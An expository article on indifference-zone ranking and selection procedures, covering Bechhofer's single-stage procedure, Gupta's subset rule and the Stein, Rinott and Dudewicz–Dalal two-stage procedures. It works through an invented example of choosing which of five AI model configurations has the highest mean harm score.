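# Indifference-zone selection procedures: guarantees for picking the best system, and how to set the margin

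## The selection problem, the margin and the guarantee

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing among a limited number of alternatives when every measurement of them is noisy. For example, a plant breeder may want the wheat variety with the highest yield, or an inventory manager may compare ordering policies on a computer model of a warehouse. The alternatives have different, unknown long-run averages, and the measurements vary from one plot or simulated month to the next. Indifference-zone procedures are one family of methods for this problem. Each procedure specifies how many measurements to take of every alternative and which alternative to select. It guarantees that the selection is right with at least a stated probability, provided that the best alternative leads all the others by at least an amount that the user chose before taking any measurements.

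The first such procedures appeared in the 1950s, for agricultural experiments and clinical trials. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, link the procedures' form to the slow pace of physical experiments, which could take so long that experimenters ran their trials in batches and made the selection after the last batch. From the 1990s, cheap computing moved much of the work to simulation, where observations arrive one at a time and a user can act on each as it arrives. Simulation researchers call the alternatives "systems", whether they are fertilizers or factory layouts.

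Suppose there are k systems, with k at least 2. Repeated measurements of system i scatter around a true mean μᵢ, which the user does not know. For the analysis, we number the systems so that μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ … ≤ μₖ, which makes system k the best, but the user does not know this order. The probability of correct selection, or PCS, is the probability that the procedure selects system k. If several systems tie for the highest mean, selecting any of them counts as correct. Choosing a system at random gives a PCS of 1/k, so the required PCS must be higher than that to be useful.

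### An invented example

Suppose a safety team has five configurations of one AI model, labelled A to E, which differ in their instructions and in the tools the model may use. In each run, the model works through a task drawn at random, and a grader scores its behaviour from 0 (harmless) to 100 (the most severe harm). Within each configuration, the scores have a standard deviation of 20 across runs. The team wants to know which configuration has the highest mean score, and it can follow up only one.

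All of these figures are invented. The "best" system in this example is the one with the largest mean harm. The mathematics is the same whether high scores are good or bad. When low scores are the goal, as with costs, users reverse the sign of the scores.

### From testing equality to selecting

A statistician of the 1940s would probably have used an analysis of variance on the team's problem. This tests the hypothesis of homogeneity, μ₁ = μ₂ = … = μₖ, by comparing the spread between the sample means with the spread within each sample. If the test rejects the hypothesis for the five configurations, the team may conclude that their mean harm scores are not all the same, but it still does not know which one is highest. If the test does not reject, the means may be equal or there may have been too few runs to detect a difference, and the team still has to follow up one configuration. Gupta and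 Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, observe that the experimenter's problems really begin with a significant result. Milton and Rizvi make the same complaint about trials meant to find the best drug or fertilizer.

A deeper problem with the test is that hardly anyone believes its hypothesis. Milton Sobel, one of the founders of the field, told Mukhopadhyay (2000), in *A Conversation with Milton Sobel*, that experimenters sometimes know from the start that their treatments differ, and that testing for "no difference" is then fruitless. Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, AKA Simulation Optimization*, find the same view among simulation researchers, in work by Conway, Johnson and Maxwell from 1959 and by Burdick and Naylor from 1966. On this view, the designs in a simulation study are known to have different means, and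 what matters is identifying the strong ones. Configurations A to E likewise have different tools, so their mean harm scores will not be exactly equal, and whether the test rejects depends largely on how many runs the team does.

Several statisticians tried to repair the test before anyone replaced it. In 1948 Frederick Mosteller tested homogeneity against "slippage" alternatives, in which one population has shifted away from the rest. In 1949 Edward Paulson considered how to divide populations into a superior and an inferior group. According to Fu and Henderson, Paulson also proposed several kinds of statistical guarantee that an experimenter might want, but gave no practical sampling rule for achieving them.

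In 1954 Robert Bechhofer took problems that statisticians had been treating with the analysis of variance and recast them as decisions about ranking. The experimenter specifies certain differences between the means and the probability of a correct ranking when those differences hold, and these determine the required number of observations. Two years later Shanti Gupta proposed subset selection, which keeps every system whose sample mean is close enough to the largest one, so that the group contains the best system with a set probability. Gupta recalled in *A Conversation with Shanti Gupta* (McDonald, 1998) that Bechhofer's paper had come out at about the time he was looking for a thesis topic. He and his adviser, R. C. Bose, thought that some experimenters would rather have a group of worthwhile candidates to study further than a single winner.

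Sobel, who went to Cornell in 1952 to work with Bechhofer, remembered that several leading statisticians expected a "revolution" that would end the overuse of equality tests. It did not come, and more than forty years later he still regretted that many university courses left the subject out.

### Why a fixed sample needs a margin

With a sample size fixed in advance, no procedure can guarantee a high probability of selecting the single best system however small its lead. Bechhofer's guarantee holds only when the best system is far enough ahead, while Gupta's procedure selects a group that may contain more than one system.

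The difficulty appears even with two configurations. Suppose the team runs A and B 100 times each and selects the one with the higher sample mean. The difference between the sample means has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2/100), or about 2.83 points. If the true means are d points apart and the sample means are normally distributed, the probability of selecting the more harmful configuration is Φ(d/2.83), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The middle column below gives this probability for 100 runs of each configuration, and the last column gives it for 10,000.

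| True gap between A and B (points) | Correct selection, 100 runs each | Correct selection, 10,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 51% |

However many runs the team chooses, the chance of selecting A and the chance of selecting B both approach one half as the gap closes, so a small enough gap makes the PCS almost as low as a coin toss. With a hundred times as many runs, the same problem occurs at gaps a tenth of the size.

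Hong and colleagues give a more general argument that a better way of analyzing the same data wouldn't help either. They treat the selection as a set of simultaneous hypothesis tests, one for each system. The null hypothesis for system j is that some other system has a mean at least as high, and selecting j means rejecting that hypothesis. The power function of this test is the probability of selecting j as a function of the true means.

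Suppose that some procedure reached a PCS of 1−α at every positive gap, with α = 0.05. Wherever j is the best system, however small its lead, its power function would have to be at least 0.95. Wherever a different system is the best, the procedure would have to select that system with probability at least 0.95, which leaves at most 0.05 for j. But for most procedures the power function is continuous, so a tiny change in the true means makes only a tiny change in the probability of selecting j. Where j ties with its closest rival, the function would therefore have to be both at least 0.95 and at most 0.05, which is impossible.

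Adding the selection probabilities when all five configurations are tied gives the same result. When A is barely ahead, the probability of selecting it must be at least 0.95, and by continuity the same must hold at the tie. This reasoning also applies to B, C, D and E, so the five probabilities would add up to at least 4.75. But they must add up to 1, because the procedure selects exactly one configuration.

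The argument depends on setting the sample size without regard to how far apart the systems turn out to be. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016), in *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best*, designed procedures that keep sampling until the evidence is clear. These need no margin as long as all the means differ, but they may never stop if two means are equal. Procedures that set their sample sizes in one or two stages still need a margin, because the top two means may be arbitrarily close and separating them may take arbitrarily many observations.

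### The guarantee

Bechhofer's way round the difficulty was to stop asking for high confidence at every gap. The user chooses a margin δ greater than zero, which Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, describe as the smallest difference that the experimenter feels is worth detecting. The user also chooses a confidence level 1−α, somewhere between 1/k and 1, so that α is the permitted probability of error. The procedure must then satisfy

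PCS ≥ 1−α whenever μₖ − μₖ₋₁ ≥ δ.

The margin splits the possible sets of true means in two. The preference zone contains every set in which the best system leads the second best by at least δ, and the guarantee applies there. The indifference zone contains every set in which the lead is smaller. It is called that because a user who sets the margin at δ has declared that it does not matter which of two systems is selected when their means differ by less than δ. (Hong and colleagues instead use "indifference zone" for the set of means on which the guarantee does apply.) In the power-function argument, the probability of selecting j must be high in one region and low in another. The margin separates these regions, which would otherwise touch at the tie, so the probability can change over a gap that extends δ on either side of it.

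The safety team sets δ = 5 and α = 0.05. If the true mean harm scores of A to E are 45, 38, 30, 30 and 22, A leads by 7 points, and the procedure must select A with probability at least 0.95. If they are 45, 42, 30, 30 and 22, A leads by 3 points. The guarantee then does not apply, even though the other three configurations are far behind, because it requires a gap of at least 5 points between the top two.

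The 95% means that, over many uses of the procedure in the preference zone, at least 95 selections in 100 would be correct. It is not the probability that the configuration the team has just selected is the most harmful one. The guarantee also requires a lead of at least 5 points between the true means, which the team never sees, and a 7-point lead between sample means does not establish this. A careful report would therefore state the condition: with 95% confidence, A is the most harmful configuration, provided that the most harmful configuration leads the next by at least 5 points.

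The term "indifference" also leaves open what happens when the lead is small. If the true means are 45, 42, 30, 30 and 22, the team has said that it can accept B instead of A, but not that it can accept E. Whether a procedure protects against selecting E is a separate question, about the probability of good selection (PGS). The formula doesn't help the team choose a margin of 5 points over 2 or 10.

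Procedures with a guarantee of this form are fixed-precision procedures. In these procedures, the user sets the confidence level, which determines the sample size. A fixed-budget procedure, as Nelson (2022) uses the term in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, starts with a set amount of sampling and allocates it to make the selection as reliable as possible.

The guarantee has to hold for every set of means in the preference zone. There are infinitely many such sets, and the PCS differs among them, so the usual solution is to compute the sample size for the hardest case, the one with the lowest PCS. In the earlier example, the means are 45, 38, 30, 30 and 22, with A at 45. If A stays at 45, raising the mean of any other configuration lowers the PCS, because that configuration's sample mean becomes more likely to exceed A's. The preference zone allows each of the other four means to rise to at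 most 40, so the hardest case is 45, 40, 40, 40 and 40.

This is the slippage configuration, in which every other system lies exactly δ below the best. Kim and Nelson note that for Bechhofer's procedure, no set of means in the preference zone has a lower PCS, so statisticians call it the least favourable configuration. The same is true of many later procedures, though each needs its own proof. When the data are normal with a common variance, the general level of the scores makes no difference, so 25, 20, 20, 20 and 20 would be just as hard. A sample large enough for the slippage configuration is large enough for the whole preference zone, so a single calculation covers infinitely many possible sets of means. Nelson calls the scenario "very pessimistic", and it would indeed be a strange coincidence if all four other systems were exactly 5 points behind the best.

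## Bechhofer's single-stage procedure for known variances

For his 1954 procedure, Bechhofer derived a formula for the number of observations from the calculation for the slippage configuration. He assumed that observations are normally distributed and independent, both within and between systems. In the simplest version, all systems also share a known variance σ², so only the means are unknown. Kim and Nelson call these assumptions unrealistic for simulation but adopt them to keep the argument short enough to follow in full. A known variance is more plausible in a laboratory that has used the same instrument for years.

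The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the margin δ and the confidence level 1−α, and look up the constant h, which depends only on k and 1−α.
2. Take n = ⌈2h²σ²/δ²⌉ observations from each system. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
3. Select the system with the largest sample mean.

For the safety team's five configurations, with δ = 5, σ = 20 and 95% confidence, h is about 2.16. The formula gives 2 × 2.16² × 20²/5² ≈ 149.3, so the team runs each configuration 150 times, 750 runs in all, and follows up the one with the highest average score. Each run has to draw its own task, because giving all five configurations the same tasks would make their scores dependent. Scores between 0 and 100 cannot be exactly normal, but the procedure uses only the averages, and an average of 150 scores is usually close to normal.

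### Why the guarantee holds

Write X̄ᵢ for the sample mean of system i. The selection is correct when the best system, k, has the largest sample mean:

PCS = P(X̄ᵢ < X̄ₖ for every i ≠ k).

Consider one rival i. The difference X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ has mean μᵢ − μₖ. Its standard deviation is σ√(2/n), because each of the two sample means contributes a variance of σ²/n. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable,

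Zᵢ = [(X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ) − (μᵢ − μₖ)] / (σ√(2/n)).

In terms of these variables, the rival falls short of the best system when Zᵢ is below the true gap between them, measured in standard deviations of the difference:

PCS = P(Zᵢ < (μₖ − μᵢ)/(σ√(2/n)) for every i ≠ k).

The true gaps are unknown, but in the preference zone each of them is at least δ. Putting δ in their place lowers the thresholds or leaves them as they were, so the probability can only fall:

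PCS ≥ P(Zᵢ < δ/(σ√(2/n)) for every i ≠ k).

The formula for n now comes in. Since n is at least 2h²σ²/δ², the threshold δ/(σ√(2/n)) is at least h. For the safety team it is 5/2.309, or about 2.165, slightly above the required 2.160 because of the rounding up. Therefore

PCS ≥ P(Zᵢ < h for every i ≠ k) = 1−α.

The last equality defines h as the 1−α quantile of the maximum of the k−1 Z variables. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, note that the two inequalities are standard devices in this field, one to remove the true means from the probability and the other to remove the variance. Because neither remains in the last line, the same table of h works for crop trials and AI evaluations.

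### Where h comes from

With only two systems there is one Z variable, and h for 95% confidence is 1.645, as in a one-sided test at the 5% level. This gives a sample size of 87 runs per configuration. If the team used 87 runs with five configurations, each of the other four would have a nearly 5% chance of getting a higher sample mean than A when its true mean is 5 points below A's. The PCS in the slippage configuration would drop to about 86%, so h has to be larger for five configurations.

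The loss is smaller than four separate 5% risks would suggest, because the four errors tend to occur together. If A's average happens to come out low, several rivals can exceed it at once. The correlation of 1/2 between the Z variables measures this overlap. For two rivals i and j, the differences X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ and X̄ⱼ − X̄ₖ share only X̄ₖ, so their covariance is the variance of X̄ₖ, which is σ²/n. Each difference has variance 2σ²/n, so the correlation is (σ²/n)/(2σ²/n) = 1/2, whatever the values of σ and n.

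A user who treated the Z variables as independent would still meet the guarantee. Kim and Nelson quote Slepian's inequality, under which positively correlated normal variables are at least as likely as independent ones to all stay below their thresholds. Assuming independence, the team would need a constant of about 2.23 and 160 runs per configuration, ten more than when it allows for the correlation. Such shortcuts were useful when computing was expensive. Ramberg's *Selection Sample Size Approximations* (1972) compared two conservative formulas for Bechhofer's sample size with the exact values.

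The exact calculation needs only a one-dimensional integral. Tamhane and Bechhofer (1978), in *A Two-Stage Minimax Procedure with Screening for Selecting the Largest Normal Mean*, restate Bechhofer's result that the lowest PCS in the preference zone is

∫ Φ(x + δ√n/σ)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all x. To see why, suppose that the best system's sample mean lies x standard errors above its true mean. A rival whose true mean is δ lower then falls short with probability Φ(x + δ√n/σ). Once x is fixed, the k−1 rivals no longer share any source of error, so their probabilities multiply. The integral averages the product over the values that x can take. The required n is the smallest one that brings the result up to 1−α, and h is the corresponding value of δ√n/σ divided by √2.

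Values of h also appear in tables of one-sided critical values of the multivariate t distribution with correlation 0.5, such as those in Tamhane's *Statistical Analysis of Designed Experiments* (2009). The entries for infinite degrees of freedom, which correspond to a known variance, are the values of h. The same tables are used to set one-sided confidence limits on how far several treatments differ from a common control, a problem Charles Dunnett treated in *Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. Every difference contains the control's sample mean, so with equal sample sizes and variances the correlation between any two differences is 1/2. In Bechhofer's proof the best system takes the place of the control, although nobody knows which system it is.

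### Why the slippage configuration is the worst case

The proof above shows which set of means in the preference zone is hardest, although it didn't need to identify that set because its lower bound holds throughout the zone. The true means can make the bound lower than necessary only at the step that replaces every gap by δ. In the slippage configuration every gap already equals δ, so the PCS is as low as the bound allows. With 150 runs of each configuration and true means of 45, 40, 40, 40 and 40, the team would select A about 95.1% of the time, which is a tenth of a point above the target because the number of runs was rounded up.

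Rizvi (1963), in *Ranking and Selection Problems of Normal Populations*, derived the worst case without relying on the normal formula. In any one set of results, raising a rival's sample mean while leaving the others alone can turn a correct selection into a wrong one but never the reverse. Rizvi proved that, similarly, the PCS never rises when a rival's true parameter increases and never falls when the best system's does. The proof covers every family of distributions with a monotone likelihood ratio, which means roughly that a higher observation is always stronger evidence for a higher parameter. The earlier step of raising every rival to exactly δ below the best is therefore valid for all of these families.

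Rizvi studied how to rank normal populations by the absolute values of their means, as one might when comparing the biases of several instruments. The general level of the means matters in this problem, though not in Bechhofer's, and the hardest case has the best population at an absolute mean of δ and all the others at zero.

### How the sample size changes

The table starts from the team's design and changes one quantity at a time, keeping the margin at 5 points.

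| Systems (k) | Confidence (1−α) | Standard deviation (σ) | h | Runs per system (n) | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 2.160 | 150 | 750 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 | 1.645 | 87 | 174 |
| 10 | 95% | 20 | 2.417 | 187 | 1,870 |
| 100 | 95% | 20 | 3.045 | 297 | 29,700 |
| 5 | 90% | 20 | 1.838 | 109 | 545 |
| 5 | 99% | 20 | 2.772 | 246 | 1,230 |
| 5 | 95% | 10 | 2.160 | 38 | 190 |
| 5 | 95% | 40 | 2.160 | 598 | 2,990 |

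Adding systems raises n slowly. Each configuration needs about twice as many runs when there are a hundred as when there are five, so the total grows mainly because there are more configurations to run. Cutting the permitted error from 5% to 1% also has a fairly modest effect, requiring 64% more runs. The standard deviation matters much more, since n is proportional to its square. Halving it, perhaps with a more consistent grader, would reduce the number of runs needed to about a quarter.

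Because the sample size depends on σ, underestimating σ makes the sample too small. If the team believes that σ is 20 when it is 40, it will stop at 150 runs instead of 598, and the 95% guarantee will not hold. When the variance is unknown, no single-stage design can give the guarantee, so procedures for that case first take a sample to estimate the variance.

### Gupta's subset rule

Gupta's subset selection, which returns a group instead of a single system, uses the same constant. The user already has n observations from each system, with n chosen for any reason whatever. The rule keeps system i if

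X̄ᵢ ≥ (largest sample mean among the others) − hσ√(2/n).

A system stays if its sample mean is within the allowance hσ√(2/n) of the largest sample mean.

The proof resembles Bechhofer's. The rule keeps the best system k as long as every Zᵢ is at most h + (μₖ − μᵢ)/(σ√(2/n)). No system has a larger true mean than k, so the added term is never negative, and the probability of keeping k is at least P(Zᵢ ≤ h for every i ≠ k) = 1−α. The proof does not require the best system to lead by a margin δ, so the guarantee holds for every set of true means.

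Suppose that the team has run each configuration 50 times and obtained these invented averages:

| Configuration | Sample mean | Kept with n = 50 | Kept with n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.1 | yes | yes |
| B | 40.3 | yes | yes |
| C | 31.2 | no | no |
| D | 36.0 | yes | no |
| E | 22.5 | no | no |

With 50 runs, the allowance is 2.16 × 20 × √(2/50), or 8.64 points. The cutoff is therefore 35.46, and the rule keeps A, B and D. If the same averages had come from 150 runs of each configuration, the allowance would be 4.99 points and the rule would keep only A and B. Bechhofer's procedure would select A from the same data and provide no conclusion about B.

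Gupta's allowance of 4.99 is just under the margin of 5 because both procedures use the same h, and Bechhofer's n is the smallest sample size at which Gupta's allowance is no larger than δ. This suggests that Bechhofer's data can support more than the claim that the selected system is the best. Fabian (1962) showed in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* that the claim can be strengthened without lowering its probability.

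Gupta's user gives up control over the size of the group. In *Optimality of Subset Selection Procedures for Ranking Means of Three Normal Populations*, Gupta and Miescke restate the aim as making the expected size as small as possible, but the rule can discard few systems when they are close. If all five configurations had equal true means, the rule would keep each of them with probability 0.95, and the group would contain 4.75 configurations on average.

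### Known but unequal variances

If the variances are known but differ, with system i having variance σᵢ², the simplest change to Bechhofer's design is to replace σ² with σᵢ² in the formula, which gives nᵢ = ⌈2h²σᵢ²/δ²⌉. Each system then gets observations in proportion to its variance, so all the sample means have the same precision, apart from rounding. The differences between them again have equal variances and pairwise correlation 1/2, so the proof and the constant h carry over. If configuration A had a standard deviation of 40 and the other four stayed at 20, A would need 598 runs and the others 150 each.

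Sampling in proportion to the variances is easy to justify but does not always take the fewest runs. Take two configurations with standard deviations of 10 and 40, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence. This allocation takes 22 and 347 runs, 369 in all. But with two systems the PCS depends only on the variance of the difference between the sample means, σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, and sampling in proportion to the standard deviations brings this variance down to a given value with the fewest runs. That takes 55 and 217 runs, 272 in all, for the same guarantee.

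Allocating observations is harder with three or more systems. The best system's sample mean is used in every comparison, so its precision matters most, but the user does not know which system is best. Bechhofer, Anthony Hayter and Ajit Tamhane looked for the allocation of a given total number of observations that maximizes the PCS. A user who prefers the simple formula keeps the guarantee but may need some extra observations.

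### The cost of fixing n in advance

Goldsman and colleagues describe Bechhofer's procedure as essentially a power calculation that finds the sample size n needed to detect differences of at least δ. The procedure fixes n before sampling begins and does not change it during sampling.

The procedure can require many more runs than necessary. If the true means are 45, 38, 30, 30 and 22, then 150 runs of each configuration give a PCS of about 99.9%, but 45 runs of each would be enough for 95%, which is 225 runs in all instead of 750. If A led every other configuration by 25 points, six runs of each would be enough. The team would probably notice such a lead within the first dozen runs, but the procedure would still require 150 runs of every configuration, including those with no realistic chance of being the most harmful.

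The team cannot plan for 45 runs or for six, because it does not know the true means when it chooses n. It also cannot watch the averages and stop when one looks far enough ahead, because the proof covers only a single comparison at a sample size chosen beforehand. Stopping early needs a rule with its own proof, as in the sequential procedures that eliminate systems while sampling continues. Tamhane and Bechhofer studied a two-stage design for known variances that drops the clearly inferior systems after the first stage and samples only the remaining ones in the second. With suitably chosen constants, this design needs fewer total observations on average than Bechhofer's single-stage procedure, whatever the true means are.

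## Two-stage procedures for unknown variances

Bechhofer's formula requires σ, which the safety team would not know before testing a new model. Two-stage procedures estimate the variances from a few runs of each configuration, then use those estimates to set the number of further runs. Their proofs have to allow for the error in the estimates.

### Why one stage is not enough

Edward Dudewicz proved in 1971 that no single-stage procedure can give the guarantee when the variances are unknown. As Jacobovic and Zuk (2017) state the result in *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations*, no such procedure keeps the PCS above the required level for every set of means in the preference zone and every set of variances.

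Suppose the team settles on 150 runs of each configuration, and A leads the other four by exactly 5 points. If σ is 20, the team selects A about 95% of the time. If σ is 40, this falls to 66%, and if σ is 200, to about 28%, not far above the 20% from choosing at random. With a larger fixed sample, the same decline occurs at larger values of σ.

A better selection rule would not help either. With n fixed, a large enough σ makes the lead so small relative to the noise (δ/σ) that the data look almost exactly like data from five tied configurations. In a tie, any rule has at least one configuration that it selects with probability 20% or less. If that configuration is the best by 5 points but σ is huge, the rule will select it at most about 20% of the time.

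The sample size therefore has to depend on the data. Kim and Nelson warn that taking a first sample and substituting its standard deviation S for σ in Bechhofer's formula does not secure the guarantee. With ten runs and a true σ of 20, S is below 16 nearly a quarter of the time, and the formula then gives at most 96 runs instead of 150. Overestimates of σ are less common than underestimates, and the extra runs they produce do not make up for the errors that underestimates cause, so a valid procedure needs a larger constant.

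### Stein's solution for two systems

Charles Stein had found the key in 1945, nine years before Bechhofer's paper. In a sample of independent normal observations, the sample mean and the sample variance are independent, so learning that S is unusually small reveals nothing about whether the mean is too high or too low. Suppose that a user takes n₀ observations, computes S² from them, and lets the final sample size N depend on S² and on nothing else. Given S², the mean of all N observations is still normal, with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Stein's theorem follows:

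(X̄(N) − μ) / (S/√N) has a t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom.

Here S comes from the first stage only, while X̄(N) uses observations from both stages. The t distribution accounts for the error in S by having heavier tails than the normal distribution. Because the user chooses N after seeing S, they can make S/√N as small as necessary without knowing σ.

This is enough for comparing two systems. The team runs configurations A and B in pairs and records the difference in score for each pair. From n₀ pairs it computes the standard deviation of the differences, S_D, and then continues until it has N pairs, where

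N = max{n₀, ⌈(t·S_D/δ)²⌉}

and t is the 1−α quantile of the t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. If A's true lead is at least δ, it is at least t estimated standard errors, because N is large enough to make δ√N/S_D at least t. The average difference has the wrong sign only if it falls short of its true value by more than that, which happens with probability at most α.

With σ = 20 in both configurations, the differences have a standard deviation of about 28.3. If the team's estimate is exactly right, the total is 108 pairs with ten initial pairs and 96 with twenty. Bechhofer's procedure, with σ known, needed 87 runs of each configuration.

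With three or more systems, the best one has to beat several others at once, and every comparison uses the best system's sample mean. The final sample sizes also differ because the variance estimates differ. Kim and Nelson describe the joint distribution of the resulting ratios as quite messy, so extending Stein's idea took another three decades.

### Rinott's procedure

Simulation researchers most often use the version from Rinott (1978), *On two-stage selection procedures and related probability-inequalities*. It allows each system to have a different unknown variance and assumes that observations are normal and independent within and between systems.

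1. Choose the margin δ, the confidence level 1−α and the first-stage sample size n₀, which must be at least 2. Find the constant h for this combination of k, 1−α and n₀.
2. Take n₀ observations from each system i and compute the sample variance Sᵢ².
3. Set Nᵢ = max{n₀, ⌈(hSᵢ/δ)²⌉}.
4. Take the remaining Nᵢ − n₀ observations from each system.
5. Select the system with the largest overall mean, computed from all Nᵢ observations.

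*Comparing Systems* (Goldsman, 2020) applies the procedure to simulations of four airline reservation systems to find the one with the longest average time to failure. The average was roughly 100,000 minutes for all four, and the margin was 3,000 minutes. Failure times are far from normally distributed, so each observation was the average of 20 simulated failure times. For 90% confidence and n₀ = 20, the constant is 2.720. One system needed 465 more observations after its first 20, and the study took about 40,000 simulated failures in total.

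The second stage usually accounts for most of the observations. Its size depends on the sample variances but not on the first-stage means, so a system that looks clearly inferior after 20 observations still gets its full allocation. However, as Kim and Nelson point out, no system's sample size depends on another system's results, so a user with k processors can simulate all the systems in parallel.

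### Where the guarantee comes from

Rinott's constant h is the solution of

∫₀^∞ [ ∫₀^∞ Φ( h / √((n₀−1)(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(y) dy ]ᵏ⁻¹ f(x) dx = 1−α,

where f is the density of the chi-squared distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. The variable x represents the error in the variance estimate for the best system, and y represents the same error for a rival. More precisely, x stands for (n₀−1)Sₖ²/σₖ², which has this distribution whatever σₖ is.

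The proof begins by treating the sample variances as given. This fixes the final sample sizes, and because the first-stage means are independent of the variances, each overall mean X̄ᵢ is still normal with variance σᵢ²/Nᵢ. In the preference zone, the best system therefore beats rival i with probability at least

Φ( δ / √(σᵢ²/Nᵢ + σₖ²/Nₖ) ).

Step 3 makes Nᵢ at least h²Sᵢ²/δ², so σᵢ²/Nᵢ is at most (δ²/h²)(σᵢ²/Sᵢ²). When we substitute this bound for both systems, δ cancels and the probability is at least

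Φ( h / √(σᵢ²/Sᵢ² + σₖ²/Sₖ²) ).

Chen and Kelton set out the remaining steps in *Inferences from Indifference-Zone Selection Procedures*. The comparisons with the k−1 rivals all share the best system's overall mean, so by Slepian's inequality the probability of beating every rival is at least the product of the k−1 separate probabilities. The last step averages this product over the possible sample variances. Once x is fixed, the errors for the rivals are independent and have the same distribution, so the average of the product is the inner integral raised to the power k−1. The outer integral then averages over x.

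The argument fails if the sample sizes depend on the first-stage means as well as the variances. Chen and Kelton tested a variant that used those means to save observations. With n₀ = 20 and a target PCS of 95%, it selected the best of ten systems only 73% of the time.

Users once looked up h in printed tables. Rossetti's *Rinott* (2022) provides open code that calculates it, and Nelson recommends simulating such constants. To simulate Rinott's h, one would draw x and k−1 values of y from the chi-squared distribution. For each rival, one would then multiply a separate standard normal variable by √((n₀−1)(1/x + 1/y)), and record the largest of the k−1 results. After many repetitions, h is the 1−α quantile of the recorded maxima.

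Rinott also offered a simpler equation, in which the power k−1 applies to the whole double integral. It gives a slightly larger h, so it is safe to use. For the team's five configurations and n₀ = 10, h is 3.70 instead of 3.69.

### The running example

The table gives h for five configurations at 95% confidence, and the final number of runs for a configuration whose sample standard deviation is 20. The last column shows how much that number varies when the true σ is 20 but the team has to estimate it.

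| First-stage runs (n₀) | Rinott's h | Runs if S = 20 | Range in nine cases out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.69 | 219 | about 80 to 410 |
| 20 | 3.39 | 184 | about 100 to 290 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 164 | about 130 to 200 |
| no limit | 3.16 | 160 | 160 |

Suppose the team takes 20 runs of each configuration and finds sample standard deviations of 23 for A, 18 for B, 20 for C, 15 for D and 21 for E. The final sample sizes are then 243, 149, 184, 104 and 203 runs, or 883 in total. Bechhofer's procedure took 750 runs when the team knew that σ was 20.

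Even with unlimited first-stage data, Rinott's procedure needs 160 runs per configuration and Bechhofer's needs 150. Rinott's needs ten more because it treats the comparisons as independent. Bechhofer's procedure also needs the extra ten if its user treats them as independent.

The two constants are on different scales. Bechhofer's sample size is 2h²σ²/δ² and Rinott's is h²S²/δ², so Rinott's h includes a factor of √2 that Bechhofer's formula has outside the constant. The limit of 3.16 is √2 times 2.23, the constant for independent comparisons with a known variance. If the team used Bechhofer's 2.16 in Rinott's formula, it would stop at 75 runs per configuration, and the PCS in the slippage configuration would be only about 82% even if S equaled σ. If it used Rinott's h in Bechhofer's formula, it would do twice as many runs as necessary.

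### Dudewicz and Dalal's weighted means

Rinott's procedure modifies one that Dudewicz and Siddhartha Dalal published in 1975. The earlier procedure has the same two stages and a similar rule for the sample size, Nᵢ = max{n₀+1, ⌈(hSᵢ/δ)²⌉}, with a smaller h. It then compares weighted means. For each system, the weights must add up to 1, the first n₀ weights must be equal, and the squares of all the weights must add up to (δ/(hSᵢ))².

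The last condition makes the estimated standard error of every weighted mean exactly δ/h. An ordinary mean would usually be a little more precise than that, because the user rounds Nᵢ up and never takes fewer than n₀ observations. By a second form of Stein's theorem, the error of each weighted mean divided by δ/h has a t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. These errors are independent between systems, so the PCS in the slippage configuration is exactly

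∫ G(t + h)ᵏ⁻¹ g(t) dt,

where G and g are the distribution function and density of that t distribution. This is Bechhofer's integral with the normal distribution replaced by the t distribution. There is no need for Slepian's inequality, which is why h can be smaller. For the team's problem with n₀ = 20, it is 3.26 instead of 3.39, and a configuration with S = 20 needs 170 runs instead of 184.

The weights can look strange, however. Suppose one configuration has very consistent scores, with S = 5, so it needs only the minimum of 21 runs. Two sets of weights then meet the conditions. In one, the last run has a weight of 0.26 and each of the first 20 has a weight of 0.037. In the other, the last run has a weight of −0.16, so a more harmful result in that run would lower the configuration's score. Jacobovic and Zuk recount that Rinott thought users would find ordinary means more appealing, and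 that Stein had made the same point about negative weights in his own work.

Jacobovic and Zuk calculated how much this preference increases the sample size when there are many systems. For a fixed n₀, the ratio of Rinott's expected sample size to Dudewicz and Dalal's approaches 2^(2/(n₀−1)) as k grows. In this limit, Rinott's procedure takes about 17% more observations with n₀ = 10 and 8% more with n₀ = 20. Their analysis uses Rinott's simpler constant, so these figures are upper limits for the original constant. They compare the sample sizes needed to prove the guarantee. The actual PCS may exceed the proven bound by different amounts in the two procedures, and they leave that comparison open.

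The order in which the quantities grow matters. If n₀ is infinite, so that the variances are effectively known from the start, the ratio rises towards 2 as k increases. Treating the comparisons as independent requires only slightly more runs with five systems (160 against 150), but the difference slowly becomes large as k increases. For most studies with a moderate number of systems, the few per cent that weighted means save will not seem worth the trouble of explaining a negative weight.

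### Choosing the first-stage sample size

A small first stage gives poor variance estimates, and h has to be large enough to compensate. With n₀ = 2, the smallest permitted value, Rinott's simpler constant for the team's problem is about 50, and a configuration with S = 20 would need almost 40,000 runs. As n₀ increases, the number of runs needed falls quickly at first and then slowly, as the table for the running example shows. Chen and Kelton found the same pattern in an experiment with ten systems, a standard deviation of 6 and a margin of 1. For 95% confidence, Rinott's procedure took 5,412 observations on average with n₀ = 20 and 5,120 with n₀ = 30. Bechhofer's procedure would need 4,210 if the standard deviation were known.

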